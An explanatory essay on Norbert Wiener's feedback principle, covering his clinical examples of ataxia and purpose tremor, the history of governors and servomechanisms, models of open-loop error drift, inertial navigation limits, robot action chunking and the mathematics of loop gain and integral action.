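# Wiener's closed-loop principle: feedback, drift and oscillation, from the cybernetics of 1948 to the governing of AI agents

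## What Wiener meant by feedback

Feedback means using information about what an action actually did to decide the next action. A cook who tastes the soup before adding more salt is using it, and so is a thermostat. Devices that work this way have existed for more than two thousand years, but *The Origins of Feedback Control* (Mayr, 1970) traces the main impetus for their general study to the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues in the 1940s. In *Cybernetics* (1948), a book on control and communication "in the animal and the machine", Wiener argued that a steam engine holding its speed and a hand reaching for a pencil depend on the same arrangement, in which the result of an action is reported back and its difference from the intended result drives the next correction.

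A heated house has all the parts of such an arrangement. The *plant* is the thing under control, here the furnace and the rooms it warms. The *set point* is the chosen value, say 20 °C. A thermometer supplies the *measurement*. If it reads 17 °C, the *error signal*, which is the set point minus the measurement, is 3 degrees, and the *controller* turns that difference into a command for more fuel. A cold night or an open window is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that moves the rooms away from 20 °C. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the measured result goes back to the controller and shapes the next command. If a clock replaced the thermostat and ran the furnace from six to ten every evening, the loop would be open, because nothing would measure the result and adjust the heating. The house would get the same four hours of heat in mild weather as in freezing weather.

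### The two patients

Wiener opens his chapter "Feedback and Oscillation" in a neurological clinic. A man walks in with an odd, uncertain gait, though he is not paralysed and can move his legs when asked. He keeps his eyes on the ground and on his legs, and starts each step by kicking the leg out in front of him. When blindfolded, he cannot stand up; he totters and falls.

The man has tabes dorsalis, a late consequence of syphilis. The disease has damaged the part of the spinal cord that receives sensation, so signals from his joints, tendons, muscles and the soles of his feet no longer reach the brain. He has lost proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. His muscles are sound and still receive commands from his brain, but the return path is broken. He keeps his eyes down because he has rebuilt the loop through vision, with some help from the balancing organs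 of the inner ear. The blindfold is a neat experiment because it removes only this visual measurement and leaves his strength and intentions unchanged.

Another man comes in. Nothing seems wrong with him while he sits at rest, but when someone offers him a cigarette, his hand swings past it. It swings back and misses on the other side, then misses again, until the movement is only a violent oscillation. If someone gives him a glass of water, these swings empty it before it reaches his mouth.

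This man's proprioception is intact. His injury is in the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, and his condition is called a purpose tremor. Wiener thinks it "likely" that the cerebellum proportions the muscles' response to the incoming sensation. Engineers would say that the fault lies in the *gain*, which is how strongly a controller responds to a given error. When the hand is ten centimetres short of the cigarette, the nervous system registers the error correctly, but the muscles make a correction far too large for ten centimetres. The hand overshoots, the nervous system correctly registers the new error, and the muscles overcorrect again.

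Wiener's two patients fail in different ways. The one who has lost his feedback does not oscillate; he loses track of his legs and falls if he cannot see. The other has his feedback intact, and it keeps him oscillating because each swing produces the error that starts the next. Wiener writes in his introduction that "an excessive feedback is likely to be as serious a handicap" as a defective one. The rule that systems without feedback drift, oscillate and fail therefore confuses two problems, and the advice to add feedback applies only to the first patient.

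Wiener distinguishes the cerebellar patient's purpose tremor, which appears when he tries to do something, from the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which typically appears at rest and often eases when the patient sets about a definite task. He mentions surgeons with Parkinsonism who operate quite efficiently. He explains the difference by supposing that the body has at least two sorts of feedback loop. A voluntary loop works on the amount of the task still undone, and postural loops maintain the general tone of the muscles. He attributes purpose tremor to the voluntary loop and Parkinsonism to the postural ones, so one has to know when a tremor appears to identify the faulty loop.

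### The signalman, the thermostat and the governor

After his clinical examples, Wiener turns to a railway signal tower. The signalman pulls levers that set the switches and raise or lower the signal arms. He would be unwise to assume that they have moved, because a switch may have frozen or a load of snow may have bent a signal arm. Every switch and signal therefore has a "telltale" in the tower that shows its actual position, and the signalman acts on that rather than on his memory of which lever he pulled.

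Wiener compares the telltale to the naval custom by which a subordinate repeats an order back to his superior. The two are less alike than he suggests, because a sailor who repeats "hard to starboard" shows that he heard and understood the order, but not that the rudder moved. The railway equivalent would be an indicator wired to the lever, which would still show that the switch had moved when it was frozen. The telltale is useful because it is wired to the switch itself. Feedback in Wiener's sense requires a report of the result, not just an acknowledgement of the command.

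In the signal tower, a human being is one link in what Wiener calls the "chain of feedback". The signalman reads the telltales and decides how to set the levers, though interlocks between them prevent some of the more disastrous combinations. Other chains have no human link. An ordinary house thermostat opens the damper or increases the flow of oil when the temperature is below the setting, and does the opposite when it is above. Wiener adds that a steady temperature depends on good design, and that a bad thermostat can send the house into violent oscillations similar to the movements of the man with the cigarette.

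His other machine is the governor of a steam engine. Two balls hang on rods from a rotating shaft that the engine drives. The faster the shaft turns, the further the balls swing outward and upward, while their weight or a spring pulls them down, so their height depends on the speed. Rods connect them to the valve that admits steam. If a mill puts a heavier load on the engine, the engine slows, the balls sink, the valve opens wider to let in more steam, and the speed recovers. If the load comes off, the engine speeds up, the balls rise and the valve closes. Wiener calls this feedback *negative*, meaning that it opposes what the system is already doing.

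The governor stabilises a speed and the thermostat a temperature. A ship's steering engine stabilises the position of the rudder. The difference between the angle of the wheel and the angle of the rudder drives the engine, which moves the rudder to remove the difference. Wiener puts ordinary human movement in the same class. A person who picks up a pencil wills the pencil picked up, not the contraction of each muscle, and few people could name the muscles. The error signal is the amount by which the pencil is *not yet* picked up, and the movement keeps reducing it.

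*The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), a sequel for general readers without the mathematics, puts the idea more plainly. It describes feedback as a way of controlling a system by "reinserting into it the results of its past performance". Mayr quotes this definition alongside a more formal one from the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, which in 1951 defined a feedback control system as one that compares two variables and uses the difference between them as a means of control. The engineers' definition is narrower because it requires a comparison, whereas Wiener's would also cover feedback that makes a departure grow.

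Definitions like these exclude some devices that look like governors. In 1745 Edmund Lee patented a windmill whose sails pivoted on their arms against a counterweight. The counterweight held the sails forward in a moderate wind, but a wind that was too strong overcame it, tilting the sails back and slowing the mill. This protects the mill from gales, but Mayr denies that it is feedback, because the mechanism responds to the wind, which is the disturbance, and nothing in it senses the mill's speed. If the mill ran too fast because the miller had taken off the grain, the sails would not slow it. Engineers now call this *compensation* or feedforward, which means correcting in advance from knowledge of the plant or the disturbance, without waiting for an error.

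### From anti-aircraft guns to purpose tremor

Wiener came to feedback through wartime work on anti-aircraft fire. By 1940 aeroplanes flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them, so gunners had to aim at where a plane was going to be. According to *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering between 1916 and 1945, the US National Defense Research Committee gave Wiener a contract in December 1940 for a general mathematical theory of prediction. He hired Julian Bigelow, an electrical engineer who had worked at the Sperry Gyroscope Company and IBM.

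The simplest way to predict a plane's path is to extend its present course in a straight line, but this fails once the first shell bursts and the pilot begins to zigzag. Wiener reasoned that the pilot's movements are still constrained. Too sharp a turn will make him black out and may break up the plane, the control surfaces take time to act, and a frightened man tends to fall back on his training. The plane's past path therefore contains some information about its future path. Because a man flew the target and another usually pointed the gun, Wiener and Bigelow needed a description of how people steer and aim to design the prediction machine. They concluded that feedback is an extremely important factor in voluntary activity.

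Engineers already knew how a feedback system breaks down. If the correction is too abrupt and there is some delay, a ship's rudder overshoots, the opposite correction overshoots further, and the steering gear goes into a wild oscillation that engineers called hunting. If people also control their movements by feedback, that control should be able to fail in the same way. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, whether there was a disease in which a patient trying to perform an action such as picking up a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth immediately answered that there was. It was called purpose tremor, and doctors often associated it with injury to the cerebellum.

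Wiener had some reason to call this "a most significant confirmation" of their hypothesis, because he and Bigelow had described the symptom from the behaviour of steering engines before they knew that the disease existed. Still, it was only one match between a fault in machines and a symptom in patients. Many mechanisms can make a hand shake, as the Parkinsonian surgeons show, and the chapter that opens with the tremor contains no measurement of gain or delay in a patient's arm. The match gave good reason to look for a badly proportioned loop in the nervous system, but it did not establish that there was one.

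The three men set out their view in "Behavior, Purpose, and Teleology", published in the journal *Philosophy of Science* in 1943. Rosenblueth had presented the ideas at a meeting in New York the year before. By Wiener's later account, the new part was their picture of the nervous system. Physiologists had tended to treat it as a self-contained organ that takes in sensations and discharges into the muscles. The three men proposed that some of the nervous system's most characteristic activities are circular processes, which leave through the muscles and come back in through the sense organs. Wiener regarded the paper as a programme for future experiments. The gunnery work that had led to these ideas was less successful for its original purpose, because conditions in anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, although the mathematics proved useful for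 smoothing noisy data.

### What Wiener inherited

Very little of the machinery in Wiener's chapter was new, and he did not claim otherwise. The oldest feedback device known to Mayr is a water clock from Alexandria in the third century BC, in which a float valve kept the flow of water constant. The thermostat goes back to Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch inventor at the English court in the early seventeenth century, who believed he needed a furnace of constant temperature to turn base metals into gold.

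Wiener credits the governor to James Watt, but English millwrights had the whirling pendulum first, and Thomas Mead used it in 1787 to control the speed of a windmill. In May 1788 Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, saw a related device in a London flour mill and wrote to Watt enthusiastically about it. By the end of the year the two men had a governor on one of their engines. They tried to keep it secret rather than patent it, but according to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, a copy appeared in 1793 and the device spread through England over the following decade.

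The mathematics of feedback also had a long history. In 1840 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, analysed a mechanism for keeping a telescope on a star as the Earth turned, and showed that such a feedback system could become unstable. James Clerk Maxwell's paper "On governors" followed in 1868, after an electrical experiment in which he had to keep a coil spinning at constant speed. Wiener calls it the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms. He chose the name *cybernetics*, from the Greek for steersman, partly in its honour, since "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. On Bissell's account Airy has a fair claim to priority, though Maxwell went further and gave the correct stability conditions for a simple model. Edward Routh in England and Adolf Hurwitz in Switzerland later independently found a general stability test for more complicated systems.

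In the twentieth century, work on feedback moved to ships, telephones and calculating machines. Nicholas Minorsky published a theoretical analysis of automatic ship steering in 1922. In August 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, realised on the Hudson River ferry that feeding part of an amplifier's output back against its input would reduce distortion, though it would also reduce amplification. His colleague Harry Nyquist published a criterion in 1932 for when such an amplifier would be stable. Wiener's chapter contains a test of this kind, and the index to the 1961 edition lists a "Nyquist diagram" there, although the page cited does not name Nyquist.

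In 1934 Harold Hazen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a general theory of the *servomechanism*, a device that uses the difference between its input and its output to drive a powerful motor. Hazen noted that whole control systems behave in the same way and can be analyzed in the same way. Bennett (1984), in *Harold Hazen and the Theory and Design of Servomechanisms*, ranks Hazen's paper with those of Maxwell, Routh, Hurwitz, Minorsky and Nyquist for its influence on the field. Several textbooks were available by the time Wiener's book came out. Murray Wiki's *Early books on control theory* lists eleven titles from 1942 to 1947, including the one by LeRoy MacColl that Wiener recommends for the precise theory.

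Wiener described his own contribution differently on different occasions. In his memoirs he claimed credit for transferring the whole theory of the servomechanism to communication engineering, a claim Mindell disputes. When Wiener proposed in 1940 to apply the theory of communication networks to servomechanisms, he did not know that Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories was publishing closely related work. Mindell argues more broadly that engineers had many "cybernetic" ideas before the word existed. Engineers also compared people to servomechanisms. Hazen described the helmsman of a small boat as a human servomechanism, and in 1945 George Philbrick, an engineer in the wartime gun-control programme, described negative feedback in human behaviour when he wrote that people are forever carrying out processes in which the "alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation".

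Mindell is persuasive about the engineering, but the engineers put a human operator into their equations because he was sitting at the controls of their machine. Wiener and Rosenblueth claimed that the loop was inside the animal, with or without a machine nearby, and that one theory would cover both. They used the theory to interpret diseases. Wiener also extended it to homeostasis, the automatic upkeep of the body's internal conditions. He points out that a change of half a degree Celsius in body temperature is generally a sign of illness and a permanent change of five degrees is barely survivable, so the body must contain the equivalent of enough thermostats and governors for a large chemical plant. These loops, which work through hormones and slower nerve fibres, run more slowly than the ones that move a hand, but he saw the same principle in them. The physiologist Walter Cannon had already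 described many such processes in a 1932 book that Wiener cites. Wiener added the claim that they belonged to the same subject as the steam engine.

The systems covered by the "one theory" share a structure of sensing, comparing and correcting, but they share the same equations only in part. The mathematics in the 1948 chapter is mostly for linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output, and few living things behave that way. Wiener conceded in the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* that the simple linear feedbacks of the early days had turned out to be "far less simple and far less linear" than they had seemed.

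### Where "open loop" and "closed loop" come from

The vocabulary came from the engineers too. According to Mayr, radio pioneers coined the word "feedback" around the beginning of the twentieth century. Hazen's 1934 paper distinguished "open cycle" from "closed cycle" control, which Mindell identifies with today's open and closed loop. Hazen wrote that in open-cycle control, something "independent of the result of the control operation", such as time, sets off the action. The furnace on a clock is an example.

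The change from "cycle" to "loop" was gradual. In the same year as Wiener's book, Gordon Brown and Donald Campbell, two engineers in the tradition that Hazen had founded, put "closed-loop control systems" into the subtitle of their textbook *Principles of servomechanisms* (1948). Three years later, Moore (1951) still used the older words in *Combination Open-Cycle Closed-Cycle Systems*. He recommended adding an open-cycle element to a feedback system as a coarse adjustment outside the loop, leaving the feedback to make the fine adjustments. For him, "open" described a way of connecting parts that could be useful.

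Wiener's own expressions are "chain of feedback" and "circular processes". His chapter on feedback does not use the phrase "open loop", and neither "open loop" nor "closed loop" has an entry in the index to the 1961 second edition. That edition puts its first eight chapters under the heading "Original Edition 1948", but its preface mentions corrections to misprints and a few errors of content, so some wording may differ from the first printing. The term "closed-loop principle" puts his idea in engineers' language, which is harmless as long as "open" is not used for every kind of failure.

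## Why errors build up without feedback

A controller that never measures its results cannot correct its errors, but it does not follow that the errors grow. Some fade without any help, some add up and some multiply. Which of these happens depends on the plant, and a one-line model covers all of them:

x(n+1) = a·x(n) + w(n)

Here x(n) is the error after n steps, the gap between the actual result and the intended one. The number *a* sets how much of that error remains one step later, and w(n) is a new disturbance that arrives in the meantime. Assume the disturbances are random and independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread; if they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average. The model has no correction term because an open-loop controller issues the same commands whatever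 the error is.

### Errors that fade, add up or multiply

When *a* is 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to 9 after one step, 3.5 after ten and 0.05 after fifty. New disturbances keep arriving, so the error never settles at zero, but the fading eventually balances them. This balance is easiest to calculate using the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent quantities add. Each step multiplies the old variance by 0.81 and adds 1, so the variance stops changing at 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, a standard deviation of about 2.3. Errors also fade in the house with its furnace on a clock. If a sunny afternoon leaves the rooms too warm, they lose heat to the outdoors faster than usual, and the excess gradually disappears.

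When *a* is 1, the effect of a disturbance never fades. If someone measures a road by counting paces, for example, one long pace near the start stays in the total for good. The variance rises by 1 at every step, so the standard deviation grows as the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000. This process is called a random walk. The average over many runs stays at zero, and any one run may return to zero, but the range in which the error probably lies keeps widening. A steady bias in one direction adds more error over a long run. If every disturbance is 0.1 too high on average, the bias alone contributes 1,000 after 10,000 steps, ten times the standard deviation of the random part. With *a* at 0.9, the same bias never contributes more than 1.

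When *a* is 1.1, the existing error grows by a tenth at every step, so an error of 1 becomes about 117 after 50 steps even if no new errors occur. A standing body behaves in a similar way, because the further it tips, the more strongly gravity pulls it over. Wiener's patient who cannot sense his legs therefore falls as soon as he cannot see them.

The table gives the standard deviation of the error for a system that starts with none.

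| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 256 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10 | about 30,000 |

Only the plants with *a* at 1 or above drift without limit. A common summary of the closed-loop principle is that without feedback "perturbations accumulate without bound". That sentence is not in Wiener's chapter on feedback, and the column for 0.9 contradicts it. It is true if the plant does not damp errors by itself.

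A house loses heat faster when it is hot, but counting this as feedback would make the claim that errors always build up without feedback true only by definition. Every plant with *a* below 1 would then have feedback, and the claim would mean only that errors accumulate where nothing stops them. Heat loss also doesn't do a thermostat's job, because it pulls the house towards a temperature that depends on the weather and the time of day, which may not be the 20 °C the owner wanted.

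A limit on the error helps little if the limit is high. With *a* at 0.999, the standard deviation levels off at about 22, but only after a thousand steps or more. After 100 steps it is 9.5, against 10 for a random walk, so a short test would hardly distinguish a plant whose error eventually levels off from one whose error never does. The opposite mistake is to assume that an error that grows early on will keep growing. *Drift No More* (2025) describes conversations in which a language model's divergence from a reference model fluctuated around a bounded level.

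### A fault that needs no disturbance

An open loop can also have a constant error from the start. Suppose the owner of the house calculates how much fuel will keep it 20 °C warmer than the street and sets the furnace to burn that amount, but the burner is partly clogged and delivers 20% less heat than the owner assumed. When it is 0 °C outside, the house settles at 16 °C instead of 20 °C. Nothing has disturbed the house and the error isn't growing, but nothing in the system will correct it.

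This is an offset rather than drift. The same fault turns into drift when the plant adds up its outputs. If a cart receives a hundred commands to roll forward one metre and rolls only 0.8 metres each time, it ends up 20 metres short. The shortfall stays at 20% of the total distance commanded, so it grows with every further command.

### An aircraft between position fixes

Regulators have quantified the drift in inertial navigation. An inertial system measures an aircraft's acceleration and rotation, and calculates from them how far it has moved since take-off. It needs no outside signal, which makes it useful over an ocean, but without one it cannot detect that its calculated position is wrong.

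Small errors grow quickly in inertial navigation because the calculation adds up acceleration to get velocity, then velocity to get position. *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy course text, gives the example of an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.02 metres per second squared. After one minute, the velocity is wrong by 1.2 metres per second and the position by 36 metres. After two minutes, the position is wrong by 144 metres, because this error grows with the square of the time.

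The aircraft's autopilot steers in a closed loop, comparing the calculated position with the planned route and correcting any difference. But the position calculation itself has no feedback, so the autopilot keeps the calculated position on the route while the real aircraft moves away from it. *Required Navigation Performance 10 (RNP 10) Operational Authorization* (2010), a US Federal Aviation Administration order for oceanic and remote routes, therefore treats steering error as insignificant compared with positioning error.

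The order applies where aircraft fly about 50 nautical miles apart. It requires the error to be less than 10 nautical miles along the route and less than 10 across it 95% of the time. The FAA's airline regulation (2014) allows an inertial system to be wrong by up to 2 nautical miles per hour on 95% of flights lasting up to ten hours. That figure covers error in any direction, and the order converts it to 1.6015 nautical miles per hour along each axis. An aircraft may therefore rely on such a system alone for 6.2 hours (10 divided by 1.6015), counted from when the crew switch the system to navigation mode. Operators must allow for headwinds, because a slower flight gives the error more time to grow. If a flight would exceed the limit, they must delay it or choose another route.

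The division assumes that the error grows in proportion to time, not to its square root, as one would expect if a sensor erred in the same direction for the whole flight. If the errors of successive hours were independent instead, the same 1.6 nautical miles in the first hour would grow to only 4 by the time limit, and the aircraft could fly for 39 hours before the error reached 10. An engineer who mistook a steady error for random noise would therefore set the limit more than six times too high. The actual growth is less regular than either formula implies. Horizontal errors also swing with a period of 84.4 minutes, so USAFA advises testing for at least 85 minutes, since an engineer running a shorter test could mistake part of a swing for drift.

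A position fix briefly closes the loop. The FAA calculates that an automatic fix from two distance-measuring radio beacons gives the aircraft another 5.9 hours, rather than the full 6.2, because the fix has its own error. A manual fix gives only 5.2 hours. Approved satellite positioning has no time limit, because each new measurement is independent of how long the aircraft has been flying.

A fix limits drift better when it corrects velocity as well as position. In the Air Force Academy's example, suppose a fix arrives every 30 seconds. If it resets both, the position error never exceeds 9 metres. If it resets only the position, the velocity error remains, and the position error just before each fix rises from 9 metres to 27 and then to 45.

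Height is a worse problem. The system has to subtract gravity from its vertical acceleration, and gravity weakens slightly with altitude. If the calculated height is too great, the system subtracts too little gravity, calculates a false upward acceleration, and raises the calculated height further. This is a plant with *a* above 1. SatSleuth, a website on satellites and navigation, gives the time constant of this instability as 9.5 minutes, so once the growth is under way, the error multiplies by about 2.7 every 9.5 minutes, or by more than 500 in an hour. Many inertial systems therefore also measure height with a barometric altimeter.

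### Robots that act without looking

The model uses a fixed value of *a*, but many real plants do not have one. Recent measurements come from robot arms, because many learned robot controllers now work open loop for short stretches. The controller observes the scene, issues a batch of actions called a *chunk*, carries it out without using new observations, and then plans the next one.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that carrying out a chunk of actions without checking in between can work much better than checking after every action. A controller that has learned by imitating an expert makes small mistakes. If it reacts after every action, its reactions can enlarge those mistakes, and the error may grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the system it controls damps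 errors by itself, a long enough chunk gives each mistake time to fade, and the error then stays within a fixed multiple of the original imitation error however long the task lasts.

Zhang and colleagues call the method "not a silver bullet" because it depends on the plant being stable. In a robot arm, that stability usually comes from a fast feedback controller that holds the arm to each commanded position. The chunk works because of this closed loop, and is open loop only in relation to the task.

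Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, investigated how often a robot's errors fade in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At thousands of points in these tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the later actions unchanged, and measured how far the result departed from the undisturbed run over 24 steps. If the fitted trend stood out from the noise, Goyal classed the error as growing when the trend at least doubled it over those steps, and as shrinking when the trend at least halved it.

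Errors shrank in 0% to 5.5% of cases and grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and on where the starting points came from. Most cases were in between. The median in the expert demonstrations corresponds to *a* = 1.009 in the model for picking up and placing a can, and to *a* = 1.026 for hanging up a tool, which requires a precise insertion.

These values depend heavily on how many steps are measured. Over the first 8 steps, between 40% and 85% of the errors counted as growing. The deviation typically rose fast at first and then levelled off, which a constant *a* above 1 cannot produce. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, though it doesn't contradict their proof. Their condition allows some growth at the start but requires decay afterwards, and Goyal mostly found a plateau. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that executing somewhat longer chunks greatly improved success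 on the same tool-hanging task. Perhaps the decay comes after 24 steps, or chunks help on that task for another reason, such as keeping successive movements consistent.

Closing the loop did not reliably help either. When Goyal let the controller replan at every step after the added error, the error's growth often became too weak to count, but the error seldom shrank. This is probably because expert demonstrations contain few examples of recovery from a mistake, so the controller has had little chance to learn how to correct one well.

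### Compensation and feedback as competitors

An open-loop controller can still compensate for a disturbance, as the tilting windmill sails do. Wiener calls compensation and feedback "competitors" to some extent, because both can make an effector (the part that acts, such as a motor) respond in proportion to its command. Their relative usefulness, he writes, "depends on the constancy of the characteristic of the effector". If a motor responds the same way each time, an engineer can measure the response once and adjust the commands to suit it. If the response varies with load, wear or temperature, that adjustment goes out of date, while a feedback system is much less affected.

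The error left by an outdated adjustment is easy to calculate. Suppose a sensor signals the furnace when a window is open, and the designer knows that an open window cools the room by 5 degrees. The furnace then runs long enough to add 5 degrees, according to the designer's model. If the furnace is 20% weaker than the designer believes, it adds only 4, and the room ends up 1 degree too cold. In general, the share of the disturbance that remains equals the proportional error in the model. Compensating with a model that is 20% wrong is still far better than not compensating. But if the furnace is more than twice as strong as the designer believes, the room ends up more than 5 degrees too warm, which is worse than if the furnace had ignored the window.

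Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, explains that feedforward needs precise information about the plant, whereas feedback depends mainly on the size of the gain. Skogestad (2009), in *Feedback*, says that with enough gain the designer needs to know only the sign of the plant's response. For a furnace, that means knowing that more fuel makes the room warmer. He adds that too much gain causes instability in all but the simplest plants. But feedforward can act sooner. It can respond as soon as a window opens, whereas a thermostat has to wait until the room has cooled.

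Because prediction and feedback have different strengths, Wiener expected that combining them would often be useful. One of his examples is duck shooting. The shooter predicts where the bird will be and uses feedback to remove the error, which is the gap between the gun and that *anticipated* position.

Wiener also describes how people drive on an icy road. With ordinary steering, they would learn how slippery the road is only when the car skidded, so they give the wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a serious skid but enough to feel how the car responds. They then use what they have learned about the car and the road to adapt their steering. Wiener calls this "informative feedback". It suits a controlled system that changes slowly. His mechanical example is a gun turret whose friction depends on the stiffness of its grease, which varies with temperature but hardly changes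 during a few swings.

### When open loop is enough

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes open-loop control as appropriate when the plant and its surroundings are repeatable enough, when feedback is unavailable, or when the action is over too quickly for a sensor to influence it. Only the first condition is a reason to expect good results. In the other two, open-loop control is the only choice.

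*Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) points out that engineers use feedback to cope with uncertainty about the plant. Feedback therefore has less to offer when the plant behaves repeatably. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) names two drawbacks that remain: feedback may make a system unstable, and it feeds sensor errors into the plant. A toaster on a timer works well enough without measuring the colour of the bread, provided that the slices and the heating element stay much the same.

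A sensor can be too noisy to be useful for control. Take the plant with *a* at 0.9, whose error has a standard deviation of 2.3 when nobody corrects it. Suppose a controller reads this error through a sensor whose random errors have a standard deviation of 5, and tries to cancel the whole reading at each step. The old error disappears, but 0.9 times the sensor's error takes its place. The standard deviation rises to 4.6, twice its value without control. A smaller correction would do less harm, but no method can get much information from a sensor that is so much noisier than the thing it measures.

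The time available also matters, although the monograph's list leaves it out. Open-loop control can be adequate even for a plant that drifts without limit, if the task ends before the error grows too large. In the random walk with a standard deviation of 1 per step, a tolerance of 10 standard deviations' worth of single-step error allows 100 steps. The 6.2-hour limit for inertial navigation rests on the same reasoning. For a plant with *a* at 1.1, the same tolerance allows only 16 steps, and relaxing it tenfold adds just 24 more.

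An action that is too fast to correct is often part of a series that can be corrected along the way. An anti-aircraft crew could not change a shell's path once they had fired it, but they could see where it burst and aim the next one differently. This feedback between shots made the firing as a whole a closed loop, even though each shot was open loop.

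## How feedback reduces error

An anti-aircraft crew could correct its aim without knowing why the last shell had missed. Whether the cause was a crosswind, a worn barrel or a misjudged range, the crew could see that the shell had burst in the wrong place. A feedback loop likewise reduces the effect of any fault that changes the measured result. Wiener derives a short formula for how much of the effect remains.

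### Wiener's formula

Wiener's diagram has a motor, a multiplier and a subtractor. The motor multiplies whatever it receives by A, so if it receives Y, its output is AY. The multiplier scales that output by λ, the strength of the feedback, and the subtractor takes the result away from X, the command that comes from outside the loop. The motor therefore receives

Y = X − λAY

Y is on both sides because the motor's input depends on its own output. Collecting the terms in Y gives Y(1 + λA) = X, so Y = X/(1 + λA). The motor multiplies this by A:

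output = AX/(1 + λA)

In Wiener's chapter, A is an operator whose effect depends on how fast the input varies. When the input is steady or changes slowly, one can treat A as an ordinary number.

The product λA is the *loop gain*, the factor by which a signal changes in one trip around the loop. If A is 100 and λ is 0.1, the loop gain is 10 and the whole system multiplies its input by 100/11, or 9.09. If a heavier load then reduces A to 80, the system multiplies its input by 80/9, or 8.89. Its response falls by about 2.2%, whereas the response of the motor alone would fall by 20%.

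The loop makes up most of the loss by driving the motor harder. When the output falls, the subtractor takes away less, so the motor receives more. With X equal to 1, the motor's input rises from 0.091 to 0.111. This 22% increase nearly cancels the motor's 20% loss.

For small changes, the loop divides any fractional change in A by 1 + λA. If B is the response of the whole system, A/(1 + λA), then differentiating it gives dB/dA = 1/(1 + λA)², and dividing by B gives

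dB/B = (dA/A) × 1/(1 + λA)

In the example, this predicts a loss of 20%/11, or 1.8%. The actual loss is larger because the loop gain drops from 10 to 8 as the motor weakens. For a change of any size, the exact divisor is 1 + λA calculated with the new value of A, which makes the divisor 9 in this case.

Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, published the same formula in different symbols fourteen years before *Cybernetics*, along with measurements. He gave an amplifier about 40 decibels more gain than it needed, a hundredfold excess in voltage, and used feedback to bring the gain back down. When the supply to its vacuum tubes changed from 240 to 260 volts, the gain varied by less than 0.01 decibels. An ordinary amplifier of similar size would have varied by about 0.7 decibels. Dividing 0.7 by 100 gives 0.007, so the measurement agrees with the formula.

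Black needed this constancy because a long telephone line has many amplifiers in series, and their errors add up. A field trial in Morristown, New Jersey, used seventy amplifiers. If seventy ordinary ones each lost 0.7 decibels at the same time, the line would lose 49 decibels, leaving about one part in 80,000 of the signal's power. If each lost 0.01 decibels instead, the line would lose 15% of the power.

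This constancy comes with less amplification. In the earlier example, the motor alone turns an input of 1 into an output of 100, but with feedback it needs an input of 11 to do the same. The loop also does not correct faults in the feedback path. If λ falls by 20%, from 0.1 to 0.08, the response of the whole system rises from 9.09 to 11.11, an error of 22%. When the loop gain is high, the response is close to 1/λ and hardly depends on the motor, so a machine with feedback can tolerate a worse motor but needs a good measuring device. Black's amplifier benefited because its feedback path was a network of passive components, which are easier to keep constant than vacuum tubes.

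### Why proportional correction leaves an error

Suppose a thermostat makes a furnace burn fuel in proportion to the error, instead of only switching it on and off as an ordinary thermostat does. It is 0 °C outdoors and the set point is 20 °C. The loop gain is 9, which means each degree of error produces enough heat to keep the house 9 degrees warmer than the air outside. The house settles at 18 °C, because the error of 2 degrees then produces the heat needed to keep it 18 degrees warmer than outdoors. It cannot settle at 20 °C, because the error would then be zero and the furnace would burn nothing.

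The fraction of the error that remains is 1/(1 + loop gain), which is 10% for a loop gain of 9 and 1% for a loop gain of 99. Raising the gain reduces the error further, but too much gain makes the loop oscillate. The owner could instead turn the set point up to 22.2 °C, which would bring the house to 20 °C in this weather. If the outdoor temperature then fell to −10 °C, the house would settle at 19 °C.

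In *On Governors* (1868), Maxwell distinguished devices that reduce an error in speed from those that eliminate it. A steam engine with Watt's governor needs a wider valve opening to carry a heavier load. The governor's balls must sit lower to hold the valve open, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly, so the speed recovers most of the way but not completely. Maxwell followed the engineer C. W. Siemens in calling such devices *moderators*. In a true governor, he wrote, the balls set in motion another mechanism that keeps increasing the resistance while the speed is too high and reducing it while the speed is too low. That mechanism can come to rest only at the normal speed. In the simplest case he analysed, the machine also makes up the turns it has lost, so a clock driven by it would still show the right time.

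Engineers call this *integral action*, because the controller responds to the running total of past error. In the house, the proportional part works as before, but the controller also adds a base level of heating. Each hour, it raises that level by enough to warm the house 5 degrees for every degree of error. If the house settles within each hour, the error halves every time, from 2 degrees to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Eventually the base level supplies all 20 degrees of warmth and the error is practically zero. On a colder night, the controller raises the base level further without needing any weather data.

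A running total cancels a constant disturbance because it can hold a constant value when the error is zero. *Physical AI* gives the general rule, known as the internal model principle. To cancel a disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the plant changes slightly, a controller must be able to generate the disturbance's pattern itself. To cancel a regular daily swing in temperature, for example, it would need to generate a 24-hour oscillation.

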